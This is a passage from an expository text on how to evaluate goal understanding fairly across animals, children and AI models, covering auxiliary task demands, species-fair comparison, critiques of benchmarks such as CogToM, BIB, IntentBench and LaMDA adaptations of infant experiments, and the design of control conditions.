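The dispute over chimpanzees was mostly about how much a success proves, but a failure can mislead too. Sarah chose the solution in only two of eight trials with the man she disliked, though she may well have understood his problems. A low score can result from the test rather than from a lack of understanding, and the risk grows when the subject is very different from the children the test was made for.

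### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish what a subject can do (competence) from what it does on a particular occasion (performance). The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in 1965. A student who cheats in an exam can perform well without competence, and one who knows the material can panic and perform badly.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) defines performance and competence in a way that also fits machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence is the system's capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions. Conditions are not fair if they let the system succeed by luck, for example because the right answers happen to be very common words. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models infer missing competence from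 bad performance but don't infer competence from good performance. This seems overstated, since AI researchers often report a good benchmark score as a capability, but failures do get less scrutiny than successes.

Many misleading failures come from auxiliary demands, which are things a task requires beyond what it is meant to measure. Meltzoff's plastic square, for example, required toddlers to have enough finger dexterity. A task can be made harder without adding an auxiliary demand. A story with five plausible goals is a harder test of goal understanding than a story with two, whereas a story that hides the agent's action in three pages of description mainly tests memory and attention.

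### Varying the conditions

Comparative psychologists faced this problem early because they gave the same tasks to very different animals. In one task, an animal learns which of two choices brings food, and the experimenter then repeatedly switches which one does. Rats get better at adjusting to the switches, but the fish that M. E. Bitterman tested in the 1960s did not. Bitterman wondered whether fish lacked the ability or whether some "contextual variable" explained the result, such as hunger or how much they liked the reward.

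A day without food affects fish and rats differently, so Bitterman could not simply make them equally hungry. He instead used systematic variation, testing the animals at many levels of the suspect variable. If fish fail to improve whether they are slightly, fairly or very hungry, hunger is a poor explanation of the failure. In *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (1975), Bitterman still thought some differences between species were real, but warned that they were harder to establish than they looked.

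Experiments with pigeons show how much such variables can matter. In a matching task, a pigeon sees a sample shape and must peck whichever of two other shapes is the same. It can learn the idea of matching or memorise the correct response to each layout, so experimenters test it with new shapes. Pigeons that had pecked the sample once or not at all during training failed this test, while those that had pecked it ten or twenty times passed. In a later study, pigeons failed despite pecking twenty times, but they had trained with two shapes, which make only four layouts to memorise. Pigeons trained with three shapes, which make twelve layouts, did about as well as monkeys. Colombo and Scarf (2020) use these results in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* to argue that many apparent gaps between species come from the conditions of the test.

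Euan Macphail took this argument much further in 1985, proposing that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence. He pointed out that there is "no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables", so an experimenter who has ruled out hunger, eyesight and the reward could still have missed something else. Colombo and Scarf reply that some explanations for an animal's failure are more plausible than others. An apparatus that stops the animal from seeing the stimulus properly is a good reason to doubt that its failure shows a lack of intelligence, but a small difference in the size of the stimuli usually is not.

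Macphail is right that no series of failures can prove an incapacity. But anyone who blames a failure on a contextual variable is also predicting that the animal will succeed once that variable changes. The pigeons did succeed when it changed, so the explanation for their earlier failure was a good one. An explanation deserves much less weight if it has failed several such tests or if nobody can test it.

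### Children on laps, apes behind bars

In *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007), the primatologist Boesch complained that researchers treated children and apes very differently and then attributed the results to their species. The children lived with their families and met an experimenter of their own species in the same room, often with a parent beside them. The apes were captive and met a human experimenter, usually through bars or a screen, and infant apes were separated from their mothers. The tasks and materials were human ones.

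Boesch reviewed 23 studies from the previous ten years and counted how many had concluded that humans were superior:

| Feature of the test | Studies with the feature | Studies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier for the apes only | 13 of 16 | 1 of 7 |
| Parent present for the children only | 11 of 12 | 3 of 11 |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 (neither feature) |

Using a human experimenter with the apes made no detectable difference. The other two contrasts are striking, but the studies also differed in what they tested. Researchers may use barriers and parents mostly in social tasks, at which children may really be better, and leave them out of visual search tests. The counts therefore cannot show that a barrier lowers an ape's score. That would require testing apes with and without a barrier, which Boesch said nobody had done.

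Children often sit on a parent's lap during these tests, which can keep them calm but could also let them pick up unintended hints, as the horse Clever Hans did from his questioners. Boesch thought a video from Warneken and Tomasello's helping experiment showed this happening.

Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, replied that experimenters do control for most of these differences. They saw no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence that apes raised by humans have more. They also saw no evidence that Western middle-class children differ from others in basic abilities at very early ages. This is compatible with much of what Boesch said about culture, because he relied heavily on false-belief tests, which most Western children pass at about four and children in some other communities pass years later.

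If apes raised by humans have more skills, though, a comparison that ignores upbringing is hard to interpret. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined nine papers that claimed an advantage for humans. None had matched the apes and humans on testing location, recruitment, relevant experience or procedure. Only one had apes and children of overlapping ages. Another compared one-year-old children with apes whose average age was nineteen.

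In one of the studies, children were better than eight apes at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. Two of the apes, Chantek and Erika, had grown up among people and so had seen a lot of pointing. They did about as well as the children. Two animals are not much evidence, but averaging their results with those of the other six had hidden how well they did.

A small change in procedure can affect results as much as upbringing. In another study, about half the children pointed from where they were at a toy less than two metres away, while all ten apes walked up to food six metres away before gesturing towards it. When Leavens and other colleagues tested 166 chimpanzees with food about as close as the toys had been, roughly half signalled without moving closer.

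Differences between children and apes sometimes persist when the groups are better matched. Wobber (2014) compared the development of apes and children, instead of testing only adult apes, and still found larger differences in social skills. Haun (2016) defended an experiment in which children and apes watched demonstrators of their own species. The children were still more likely to give up a method that worked after seeing three peers prefer another.

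### A failed attempt shown to three species

The largest of the nine comparisons included a task close to Meltzoff's. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave a battery of sixteen tasks to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. One of the tasks tested whether subjects understood what a person was unsuccessfully trying to do. Children were right in 85 per cent of trials, chimpanzees in 59 and orangutans in 56. But the groups differed in much more than species:

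| | Children | Apes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | About two and a half | Chimpanzees 3 to 21, orangutans 3 to 10 |
| Home | A medium-sized German city | Sanctuaries and a care centre |
| Language | About a year of using it | None |
| Experimenter | Own species | Another species |
| Company | A parent, told not to help | No parent |
| Place | A child laboratory | A familiar room |
| Barrier | Plexiglas window | Plexiglas window or mesh |
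| Schedule | Five days within two weeks | Consecutive days, eight on average |

Some of these differences favoured the apes. They knew the room, and in a separate test they were bolder with new people and objects. The children sat behind Plexiglas too, so the barrier was better matched than usual.

The best defence of the result is that children and chimpanzees both averaged 68 per cent on the battery's other tasks, which covered space, quantity and causes. If the chimpanzees had been nervous, distracted or unable to see properly through the window, they should have done worse on those tasks too. This makes a general handicap unlikely, but it does not rule out one that affects only social tasks, such as having to read the intentions of another species. Herrmann and colleagues answered that earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no significant effect of using a human instead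 of an ape. The children's language, or their greater experience of watching people handle objects, could still explain the result.

### Auxiliary demands on language models

The form of a question can hide a language model's abilities. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested this with an idea from child psychology. Auxiliary demands, which are separate from the ability being tested, should hurt weaker subjects more, as they hurt younger children more. They measured each of four abilities in two ways, one more demanding than the other.

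The researchers tested two kinds of reasoning, completing patterns of digits and solving puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one such puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so the coat costs $1.50, not the tempting $3. For both kinds, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. For word prediction and grammar, the researchers either asked the model a direct question or measured the probabilities it gave to words and sentences. For example, they could ask whether "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs" was better English, or check which sentence the model gave a higher probability.

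The researchers tested thirteen models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Models generally scored better with the less demanding method, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The change in the gap with size was statistically significant for every ability except the puzzles, where larger models often chose the tempting answer. In the Pythia family, the gap changed little with size on several tasks. The researchers also followed a single model through its training, and its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding methods.

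These results are now dated, because the models had learned only to predict text, with no further training in answering questions, and were much weaker than the leading models of 2026. When a leading model gets a story about goals wrong, it has probably still understood the instruction to reply with 1 or 2. The results still matter for small models, such as those tested in *BabyReasoningBench*, for which a direct question may be the hardest part of the item.

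Later work drew attention to another limit, the amount of computation a model can do before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that must answer at once to a person doing a sum in their head, and a model that can write out its reasoning first to a person with pen and paper. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when they let it reason for longer. The same model can therefore fail or pass the same item depending on how long it is allowed to reason.

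A less demanding measure is not always a more valid one. The probability of a sentence is a fairly direct sign of whether a model treats it as grammatical. But the probability of "he wants the coffee" also depends on how often people in stories want coffee, so an evaluator who looks only at that probability may be measuring how common the goal is, not whether the model inferred it from the agent's actions. The change in probability when the agent reaches for the tea bags instead is more informative. Multiple choice can also be the more demanding format. Hu and Frank acknowledge that another group found models did better when writing answers than when choosing them, perhaps because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

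### Matching instructions and practice

In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone brought the distinction between competence and performance into comparisons of people and machines. He argued that such comparisons should be "species-fair", so that neither side faces an obstacle that the other does not.

Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", for example, "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. Millière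 and Rathkopf take this as evidence that the original comparison placed weaker auxiliary demands on the people than on the models.

Matching can also mean giving the model less help. Meltzoff gave toddlers the objects without asking them a question. Asking a model "What was the man trying to do?" tells it that he was trying to do something, which the toddlers had to notice for themselves. For a closer match, an evaluator could ask the model what it would do with the object next, and include the baseline and adult-manipulation conditions.

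Even identical tasks can be an unfair comparison if the two sides have to perform them differently. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had three leading models of the time control a ball in a simulated arena and look for rewards. The models did the same forty tasks that 59 children aged six to ten had played, and the children did better. But the models had to write commands such as "turn 90 degrees" and saw nothing new until the whole list of commands had run. Part of the gap may come from not seeing the result of each command before the next one ran.

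### Two ways to underrate a model

Millière and Rathkopf identify two errors that can make a competent model look incompetent. The first is overlooking an auxiliary factor. In one example, models could continue letter patterns but did much worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models of the time did badly without a tool for running code.

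Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give the example of adding large numbers. Models receive text in chunks of several characters, and the usual way of dividing long numbers can line up digits with different place values. Dividing the numbers from right to left greatly improved the models' arithmetic. Dogs had a similar problem in tests of whether they could track a hidden reward. They followed the container that had carried it, and did better in tasks without that distraction.

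The second error is to deny that a model has an ability because it does not use the human method. A model that adds numbers by a general procedure no person uses can still add. Similarly, a model might infer goals without imagining itself in the agent's place or doing anything like inverse planning. The definition of goal understanding given at the outset does not specify a method.

This tolerance of different methods could make a claim of competence hard to refute. If any method will do, finding something strange inside the model would not count against the claim, and even looking up answers in a huge list of stories and their goals would count as competence. Millière and Rathkopf answer that the method has to be robust and general. The list is neither, because it fails on any story it doesn't contain. This requirement makes the claim refutable, provided the evaluator says in advance how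 far the ability should extend. Goal understanding should extend at least to unfamiliar agents and to changes in the situation that change the answer.

The objection is stronger against someone who uses both principles together, because they could accept any method when the model succeeds and blame an auxiliary factor whenever it fails. Millière and Rathkopf consider a version of this worry. Small networks trained on a kind of arithmetic can learn a general procedure but still give wrong answers, because memorised answers interfere with it. A critic might call that competence fragile. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the procedure must be there because researchers can isolate it.

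That reply is convincing for the small networks because researchers examined their internals and found the procedure. Without such evidence, anyone who excuses a failure should have to show that the model succeeds when the demand is removed, and that it struggles with other tasks that make the same demand but involve no goals. If counting is the excuse for failing a story with nine boxes, the model should also have trouble counting boxes in a story with no agent. Herrmann's tasks about space and quantity provided a similar check for the apes.

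Leavens and colleagues make a more radical objection. Nobody can observe a mental state separately from behaviour, so they argue that no experiment can refute the claim that a mental state caused the behaviour, and that a demon as the cause would explain the results equally well. Like the logical problem, this objection is less serious for goal understanding, which does not require a claim about hidden mental causes.

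### What an evaluator should report

Every test of a model involves choices that can raise or lower the score, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The effects below are possibilities to check, and their size will differ between models.

| Choice | How it can inflate the score | How it can lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "You are a child psychologist" may bring a published result to mind | "Use only the facts stated" may discourage inferring an unstated goal |
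| Examples | They may teach a shortcut, such as choosing whatever the agent failed to do | Without them, the model may misunderstand what kind of answer to give |
| Reasoning | The model has more chance to recognise a famous experiment | An immediate answer may leave too little computation to combine the action with the situation |
| Response format | The options may name a goal the model would not have thought of | Tempting wrong options or strict marking may reject a reasonable answer |
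| Number of samples | Counting the best of several answers rewards guessing | Requiring every answer to be right punishes an occasional slip |

Examples about something other than goals, such as the colour of a box, can teach the format without teaching the inference. If the model reasons before answering, the evaluator should report how much reasoning the settings allowed. With multiple choice, it helps to change the order of the options and to give some items without options.

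The evaluator can then apply Bitterman's method by varying these choices and reporting the whole range of scores. Someone who tries twenty prompts will probably find one that works well by luck, so choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting the score on another is safer than reporting only the best setting.

The number of samples matters because models usually choose their words partly at random. Mecattaf and colleagues set this randomness to its minimum but still got varying answers, so they ran each model three times on every task. How an evaluator combines the runs can matter more than how many there are. If at least one correct answer in five counts as a pass, a model that guesses between two options will pass 97 per cent of the time. If the evaluator takes a majority vote of eleven independent runs, a model that answers an item correctly 60 per cent of the time will pass it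 about 75 per cent of the time. Reporting the share of correct answers on each item, along with the number of runs, avoids both distortions.

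## Turning a child's test into text or pictures

Rewriting a child's test for a language model can change the test more than any choice of prompt. In Meltzoff's test, toddlers watched an adult try to pull a dumbbell apart and were then handed the dumbbell. A language model cannot pull a dumbbell apart, so an evaluator has to describe or show the adult's attempt and ask for an answer in words.

A written scene reveals which details matter because its writer has already selected them. A toddler at Meltzoff's table saw the man's face, sleeves and hands and the tabletop all at once, and had to notice that the slipping hand was important. A sentence about the same event mentions the hand, the dumbbell and little else. Text also omits the strain in an arm and the pause before a second try unless the writer describes them, and the description can reveal the goal, as "struggling to reach" would in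 a written version of Sarah's films. Pictures and videos avoid some of these problems, but the model then has to recognize what they show.

### Infant experiments as a chat with LaMDA

Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, turned twelve classic experiments into conversations with LaMDA, a language model that Google built for dialogue. They reused the questions children had been asked aloud almost word for word, described puppet shows in writing, and asked LaMDA a question where infants had looked or reached. They ran each task ten times, with new names and objects because in a pilot LaMDA had cited the published papers.

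Two of the researchers and two blind coders scored the answers from 0 to 5. A 0 meant that LaMDA had failed a control question, made something up or said something irrelevant. Scores of 1 to 4 stood for human-like answers that were under 25, 25 to 49, 50 to 74 and 75 to 99 per cent correct. A 5 meant that every answer was correct, which the rubric treats as equal to a child's performance. Four of the tasks involved goals:

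| Original experiment | What the researchers asked of LaMDA | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Jump with nothing to jump over | Whether it recognised an actor's way of reaching a goal as irrational | 4.2 |
| Hand and two toys | Which object the actor would reach for after the objects swapped places | 1.98 |
| Helper and hinderer | Which of the two it would rather engage with | 5.0 |
| Helping an adult | Whether it offered help, in two conditions | 4.28 and 3.62 |

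The low score for reaching is hard to interpret because the scale combines wrong answers with irrelevant ones. A right answer gets 5 points, a wrong one gets 1, and an irrelevant one gets 0. A model that predicts the wrong object about three times in four and the right one otherwise would average about 2. So would a model that answers correctly four times in ten and rambles the rest of the time. The average therefore doesn't distinguish a fairly consistent but wrong expectation about the actor from a failure to answer most of the questions.

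The researchers describe averages of about 2.9 in two of their four domains as chance, but the scale has no fixed chance level. Guessing between two objects would give an average of 3 if wrong guesses earn 1 point, while guessing on an open question would earn almost nothing.

LaMDA's score of 4.2 for recognising irrational action is weaker evidence than it appears. The infant study relied on a control group that saw needless jumps from the start, but the researchers report only one condition for LaMDA. A model could therefore score well by calling any roundabout behaviour irrational, without considering whether anything was in the way.

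LaMDA chose the helper every time, and this was the only task on which it got full marks. But the large replication with infants failed, so this score can't show that LaMDA matched them.

The helping task has the most useful contrast, because toddlers tend to help when someone drops an object by accident but not when they drop it on purpose. LaMDA often offered to help, sometimes even when the person had dropped the object on purpose. Kosoy and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the model had difficulty telling when someone needs help. A model that always offers help would pass the accidental condition and fail the deliberate one, so the two results need to be reported separately.

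The paper's text and its table of scores describe the two conditions differently. In the text, a person drops something either by accident or on purpose. The table labels the conditions "Out of Reach" and "Physical Obstacle", which both sound like situations in which the person needs help. If the labels are correct, neither 4.28 nor 3.62 measures how LaMDA responded to a deliberate drop. If the text is correct, one of them does, but a reader cannot be sure which.

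Kosoy and colleagues suggested that people can learn the core of social and moral understanding from language, while understanding objects and actions may take experience of the physical world. The goal tasks only weakly support this. The jump and reaching tasks both test how infants understand actions, and the researchers put both in their "perception" domain, yet LaMDA's scores on them differ by more than two points. The researchers attributed its success with efficient paths to social understanding, but the conversion to text could equally explain it. Unlike a question about odd behaviour, a written reaching task requires the reader to keep track of which object is where after a swap.

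LaMDA's performance is also weak evidence of what children can learn from language alone, because it was trained on far more words than any child hears. *BabyReasoningBench* is better suited to that question, since its tasks are meant for models trained on material such as conversations between caregivers and children. We can infer little about the models of 2026 from LaMDA's scores, but the problems with converting the tasks remain.

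### A sword, some bamboo and a cat

*CogToM* has 8,513 questions in Chinese and English, 105 of which adapt Meltzoff's failed-attempt task. In the published example, a man called Kazuha stands in a courtyard with a sword, in front of some bamboo. He swings, and the sword makes a piercing sound, narrowly misses the bamboo and scratches a passing white cat. The scene ends: "Kazuha believes that he did not achieve his goal just now." The model then has to choose which behaviour would achieve the goal:

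- cutting the bamboo with an axe, which is the correct answer;
- cracking a whip loudly;
- killing the cat with a kitchen knife;
- performing a sword dance.

The wrong options are well chosen, because a model that matched only the movement of the swing or its most noticeable effect would get the item wrong. The cat option matches the accidental outcome, the whip option matches the noise, and the dance option matches the movement. The correct option replaces the sword with an axe, so a model cannot find it by matching the tool.

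The last sentence of the *CogToM* scene is a more serious problem because it states that Kazuha had a goal and missed it, whereas Meltzoff's toddlers had to notice for themselves that the adult was attempting something. Without that sentence, Kazuha could just have been practising with his sword, and the dance would be a reasonable answer. The phrase "narrowly missing the bamboo" also suggests what he was aiming at.

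Even with these hints, the scene does not quite settle the answer, because a man who wanted to kill the cat and only scratched it would also believe he had failed. Readers choose the bamboo partly because Kazuha is standing in front of it, and partly because cutting bamboo is a much more ordinary use for a sword than killing a cat. In the terms of the coffee example, their choice may depend mostly on the prior.

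The published example has no baseline condition to show how much models rely on what they already know about swords rather than on the man's failed swing. A baseline could keep the man, the sword, the bamboo and the cat, leave out the swing and the sentence about failure, and offer the same four options as things he might want to do. If models chose the bamboo 90 per cent of the time without the swing and 95 per cent with it, the item would mostly measure their knowledge of what people do with swords.

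Human agreement cannot replace this check. The researchers wrote a few examples for each task and had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, generate most of the rest. Pairs of graduate students then answered the questions independently and chose the same answer on 95.79 per cent of the failed-attempt items. This shows that readers find the intended answer clear, but they might find it just as clear without the failed attempt.

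GPT-5.1 was also one of the 22 models the researchers tested, which could give it an advantage on questions it had helped write. Any advantage was probably modest, because people corrected its answers and Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, did about as well or better overall.

The models had to reply with a letter and no reasoning. Each question appeared five times with the options in different orders, and guessing would get 25 per cent right. Across all 46 tasks, early models such as Llama 2 got about 45 to 55 per cent right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max got more than 80 per cent.

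The researchers show results for each task and category as charts. They describe performance on emotion, desire and non-literal language as near the ceiling, with most results between 80 and 95 per cent, and do not include intention in that group. Within intention, they single out questions about harmful intentions as unusually difficult. An average for the whole category would in any case be an odd measure of goal understanding, because its seven tasks test quite different things:

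| Intention task | Questions | Annotators agreed | Questions with confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a failed action | 105 | 95.8% | 5.3% |
| Telling apart two people who caused the same harm | 182 | 98.8% | 4.1% |
| Comparing intended harm with actual harm | 186 | 92.9% | 1.2% |
| Predicting the next action | 107 | 76.6% | 14.4% |
| Understanding a hint | 99 | 83.3% | 11.5% |
| Seeing through exaggeration or feigned weakness | 110 | 100% | 1.0% |
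| Understanding a figure of speech | 114 | 100% | 0% |

In the example for figures of speech, a mother compares her son's room to a pigsty. A model can understand this comparison without being able to infer a goal from an action. The questions about completing a failed action and predicting the next action come closest to testing goal understanding as defined at the outset, but together they make up fewer than a quarter of the category's 903 questions.

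Predicting the next action is also the task people agreed on least. In its published example, two friends planning a trip notice that someone they have not invited is listening. One glances at the other, who shakes her head and goes back to the travel guide. The official answer is that the first friend will suggest moving, but he could just as plausibly ignore the listener and keep talking. The researchers revised or discarded the questions they found defective, but people may disagree about a question like this one even if it has no defect, because the story leaves the goal uncertain.

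*CogToM* acknowledges that turning visual tasks into text makes them less like the original assessments, and that multiple choice may miss how people understand one another in open conversation. Multiple choice also makes this task easier, because Meltzoff's toddlers had to come up with the target act themselves, whereas a model sees it in a list.

### The same videos for infants and machines

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses no words, only short silent animations of simple shapes moving around a grid seen from above. Each test begins with eight videos of a shape behaving consistently, such as always going to the same one of two objects. It then shows two endings, one expected and one unexpected, as in the infant experiments on reaching and jumping.

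The researchers tested small neural networks made for this purpose, not language models. They first trained the networks on up to 28,000 sequences of ordinary behaviour in the same kind of grid. Each network learned to predict either the next frame of the video or the shape's next move, and the researchers measured surprise by its largest prediction error. A network got an item right if this error was larger for the unexpected ending, so guessing would score 50 per cent. This measure is closer to looking time than a spoken answer is, because nobody asks the network about goals.

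In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) then showed the videos to 58 eleven-month-olds over video calls, with 47 to 49 infants in each task. Infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in two of the six tasks, as they had in a smaller first experiment. They expected the shape to go to its usual object after the objects swapped places, and to take a direct path once an obstacle was gone.

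*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) collected later attempts to solve the benchmark and added a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The table compares the infants with the original networks, this transformer and a Bayesian model, which infers goals by a method similar to inverse planning. The machines' scores are percentages correct.

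| Expectation | 11-month-olds | Three original networks | Transformer | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shape goes to the same object, not the same place | Yes | 26–48 | 74 | 99.7 |
| A preference belongs to one shape and not to a newcomer | No clear evidence | 48–50 | 50 | 99.2 |
| The shape changes objects only if its favourite is walled off | No clear evidence | 72–81 | 79 | 99.7 |
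| The shape takes the direct path once the obstacle has gone | Yes | 93–99 | 96 | 94.9 |
| The shape ignores a key it no longer needs | No clear evidence | 99–100 | 98 | 98.8 |

Some of the high scores come from shortcuts. In the last task, the shape at first has to fetch a key to remove a barrier around its object. The original networks did almost perfectly when the barrier was gone, because they had learned that shapes go straight to objects. When the barrier was in place, they got only 47 to 63 per cent right. Li and colleagues' transformer fell from 98 per cent without the barrier to 21 per cent with it. Testing only one version would have given a misleading picture of what these networks had learned.

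Low scores can be informative too. The two networks that scored about 48 per cent on the first task tended to predict that the shape would go to whichever object was closer. The one that scored 26 per cent had learned to predict that the shape would go to its usual place. The researchers could tell these errors apart because they had designed each pair of endings to test a specific alternative explanation.

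Li and colleagues also tested their transformer on eight new tasks, including a pair about belief. The transformer got 97.5 per cent right when the shape had seen an object move and 2.4 per cent when the shape had not. The scores differ because the transformer predicted in both cases that the shape would go to where the object really was, which was correct only when the shape had seen the move. An evaluator who used only the first task would have reported near-perfect performance.

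On four of the six tasks, the infants did not clearly behave as the benchmark's design predicted, so the answers it counts as correct may not match what infants expect. Earlier studies had found the predicted expectations in infants of about that age or slightly older, and Stojnić and colleagues suggest that changes to the display may be responsible for the difference. For example, infants may not have understood what an unfamiliar key did, whereas earlier studies had used familiar tools, such as a cloth that brings a toy closer when pulled. If so, converting a test can make it invalid even for the children it was designed for.

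In the sixth task, a shape took pointless detours from the start. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants still expected it to move efficiently later, but the evidence is thin. Infants did not look significantly longer at the inefficient ending. The researchers based their conclusion on finding no significant difference between infants' looking patterns in this task and in the task with the efficient shape.

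The researchers also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' across all six tasks. A hypothetical model that was never surprised came closer to the infants than any of the three networks, because the infants showed little difference between endings on several tasks. Matching children across all the tasks is therefore a poor target unless the children have clearly shown the ability being tested.

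The Bayesian model outperforms the infants on nearly every task, but its designers built in assumptions about how agents pursue goals and gave it the type and position of every object. Its success shows that those assumptions are enough to solve the tasks, but not that a system could work them out from the videos.

### Photographs, maps and first-person video

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so an evaluator can show them a scene without describing it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, tested 37 of these models on IntentBench, which has 100 questions about the intentions of people in single images, many of which show ambiguous everyday scenes. Every model scored above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, larger models generally did better, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, came close to the human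 level.

Twenty-two college students provided that human level. The researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80 per cent of them answered correctly, so people were bound to do well on the final version. This sensibly removes confusing questions, but it also tends to remove scenes in which the goal is truly uncertain.

A single image also makes it easy to guess the goal from the setting. A woman in a kitchen with her hand near a kettle probably wants a hot drink, whatever her hand is doing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that understanding an intention may require only associations between actions and their surroundings, and that similar images may be common in training data. Researchers could estimate this effect by hiding the person in each image and asking what someone there would probably be trying to do. High scores on IntentBench would be stronger evidence of goal understanding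 if models did much worse on these altered images.

*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with pictures in which the setting alone does not give the answer. The pictures show an astronaut crossing a planet on foot, sometimes taking a detour to avoid a type of ground or to collect a package. The models had to use the route to rate how tiring each type of ground was for the astronaut and how much the astronaut liked each package. An astronaut who takes a long detour to collect a package, for example, presumably likes it a lot.

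The researchers first asked simple questions about each picture, such as how many packages it contained. Most of the models struggled even with these, so their poor ratings may reflect poor vision more than a poor grasp of goals. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, could usually count the packages, but its ratings, like those of the other models, matched people's average ratings only weakly. Its mistakes are therefore better evidence of a problem with the inference itself. In one picture, the astronaut seemed to go around an inner patch of ground to avoid it, but GPT-4V rated the ground inside and outside the patch as equally tiring.

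The wording of the questions may have contributed. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* includes the prompts in its supplement, and one asks how easy it is to cross the ground on a scale from 0 (extremely easy) to 10 (extremely exhausting). A reader who overlooks the labels will give easy ground a high number, because the question asks how easy it is. When the researchers let GPT-4V reason step by step, its ratings of the packages agreed better with people's in one condition, but its ratings of the ground ran opposite to theirs. Reading the scale backwards would produce this reversal, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

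Small changes mattered even more for Fuyu, a much smaller model. In a different task about two balls, removing the quotation marks around the letters "A" and "B" flipped some of its ratings from 0 to 100 or from 100 to 0. The researchers also checked two larger models, whose ratings barely changed, so this is mainly a concern for small models.

A prompt can give away the goal even when it includes a picture, as in another of their tasks, about helping and hindering. Two figures, Red and Blue, move around a grid, and Blue can push boxes. The prompt explains that Red wants to reach a star within ten steps and that Blue wants either to help or to hinder. The model then rates which of the two Blue intended. Infants had to work out the climber's goal, but here the model only has to judge how Blue's actions affect a goal stated in the prompt. The task is still a reasonable test of reasoning from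 a goal to the actions that serve it, but it should not count as a test of inferring Red's goal.

Videos show how an action unfolds, which a single picture cannot. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) uses first-person recordings and asks questions such as what the person wearing the camera will try to do next. Adjusting the models' internal signals as they answered, without retraining them, improved their answers about goals, beliefs and actions. So at least some of the original mistakes came from how the models used the video, not from a complete lack of the ability. The method aims to improve both visual attention and reasoning, so it is hard to tell which of the two had caused the mistakes.

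Models were still weak at basic vision in early 2026. *BabyVision* (2026) contains 388 questions on skills such as tracking moving objects and judging location, and the models it tested did substantially worse than people. A model that loses track of the circle in the jumping cartoon cannot judge whether its jump made sense. Models have improved quickly, so an evaluator should check these skills in the model being tested instead of relying on older results. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares vision-language models with children on cognitive tasks. Such comparisons are most useful when the children have also taken the converted version.

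### What a conversion has to preserve

The sword scene would need only a few changes to become a better test. In one version, Kazuha stands between some bamboo and a straw practice target. He turns to the bamboo and swings, and the blade passes just in front of it. He steps closer and swings again, and the blade passes just above it. He then hands over the sword, and the model has to say what it would do next. In the other version, he turns to the straw target and the same things happen. Neither version mentions a goal, a miss or a failure, and the right answer depends on which way he turned.

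A model could still pass by choosing whatever Kazuha last faced, so this pair would not be enough by itself. It does keep the parts of Meltzoff's test that the original item lost, and the same four parts are worth checking in any conversion:

| What to preserve | What to check | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The unstated goal | Remove every word that names the goal, or reveals that there is one, and see whether the item still has a clear answer | Kazuha "did not achieve his goal" |
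| The contrast | Include both versions from the children's study and report their scores separately | LaMDA's offers of help after accidental and deliberate drops |
| The baseline | Ask the same question without the agent's attempt, or with the agent hidden | A kitchen scene that suggests a hot drink whatever the person is doing |
| The kind of response | Have the model predict, choose or act as the child did, and note any help the new format gives | A list that contains the act toddlers had to think of themselves |

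## Control conditions that separate goal inference from its rivals

A model could answer both versions of the rewritten sword scene correctly just by naming whatever Kazuha last faced. An evaluator can detect this shortcut with a third version, in which Kazuha swings at the bamboo and then turns to brush a leaf off the straw target. Anyone who has followed his actions will still say bamboo, but a model using the shortcut will say the target. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes this kind of control as perhaps the most important principle of evaluation, and one AI researchers largely ignore.

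Controls are easiest to interpret when two versions of a task are nearly identical. Psycholinguists call two versions a minimal pair if they differ only in the detail that should change the answer. If a model reliably answers them differently, that detail must be the reason.

### Altered false-belief stories

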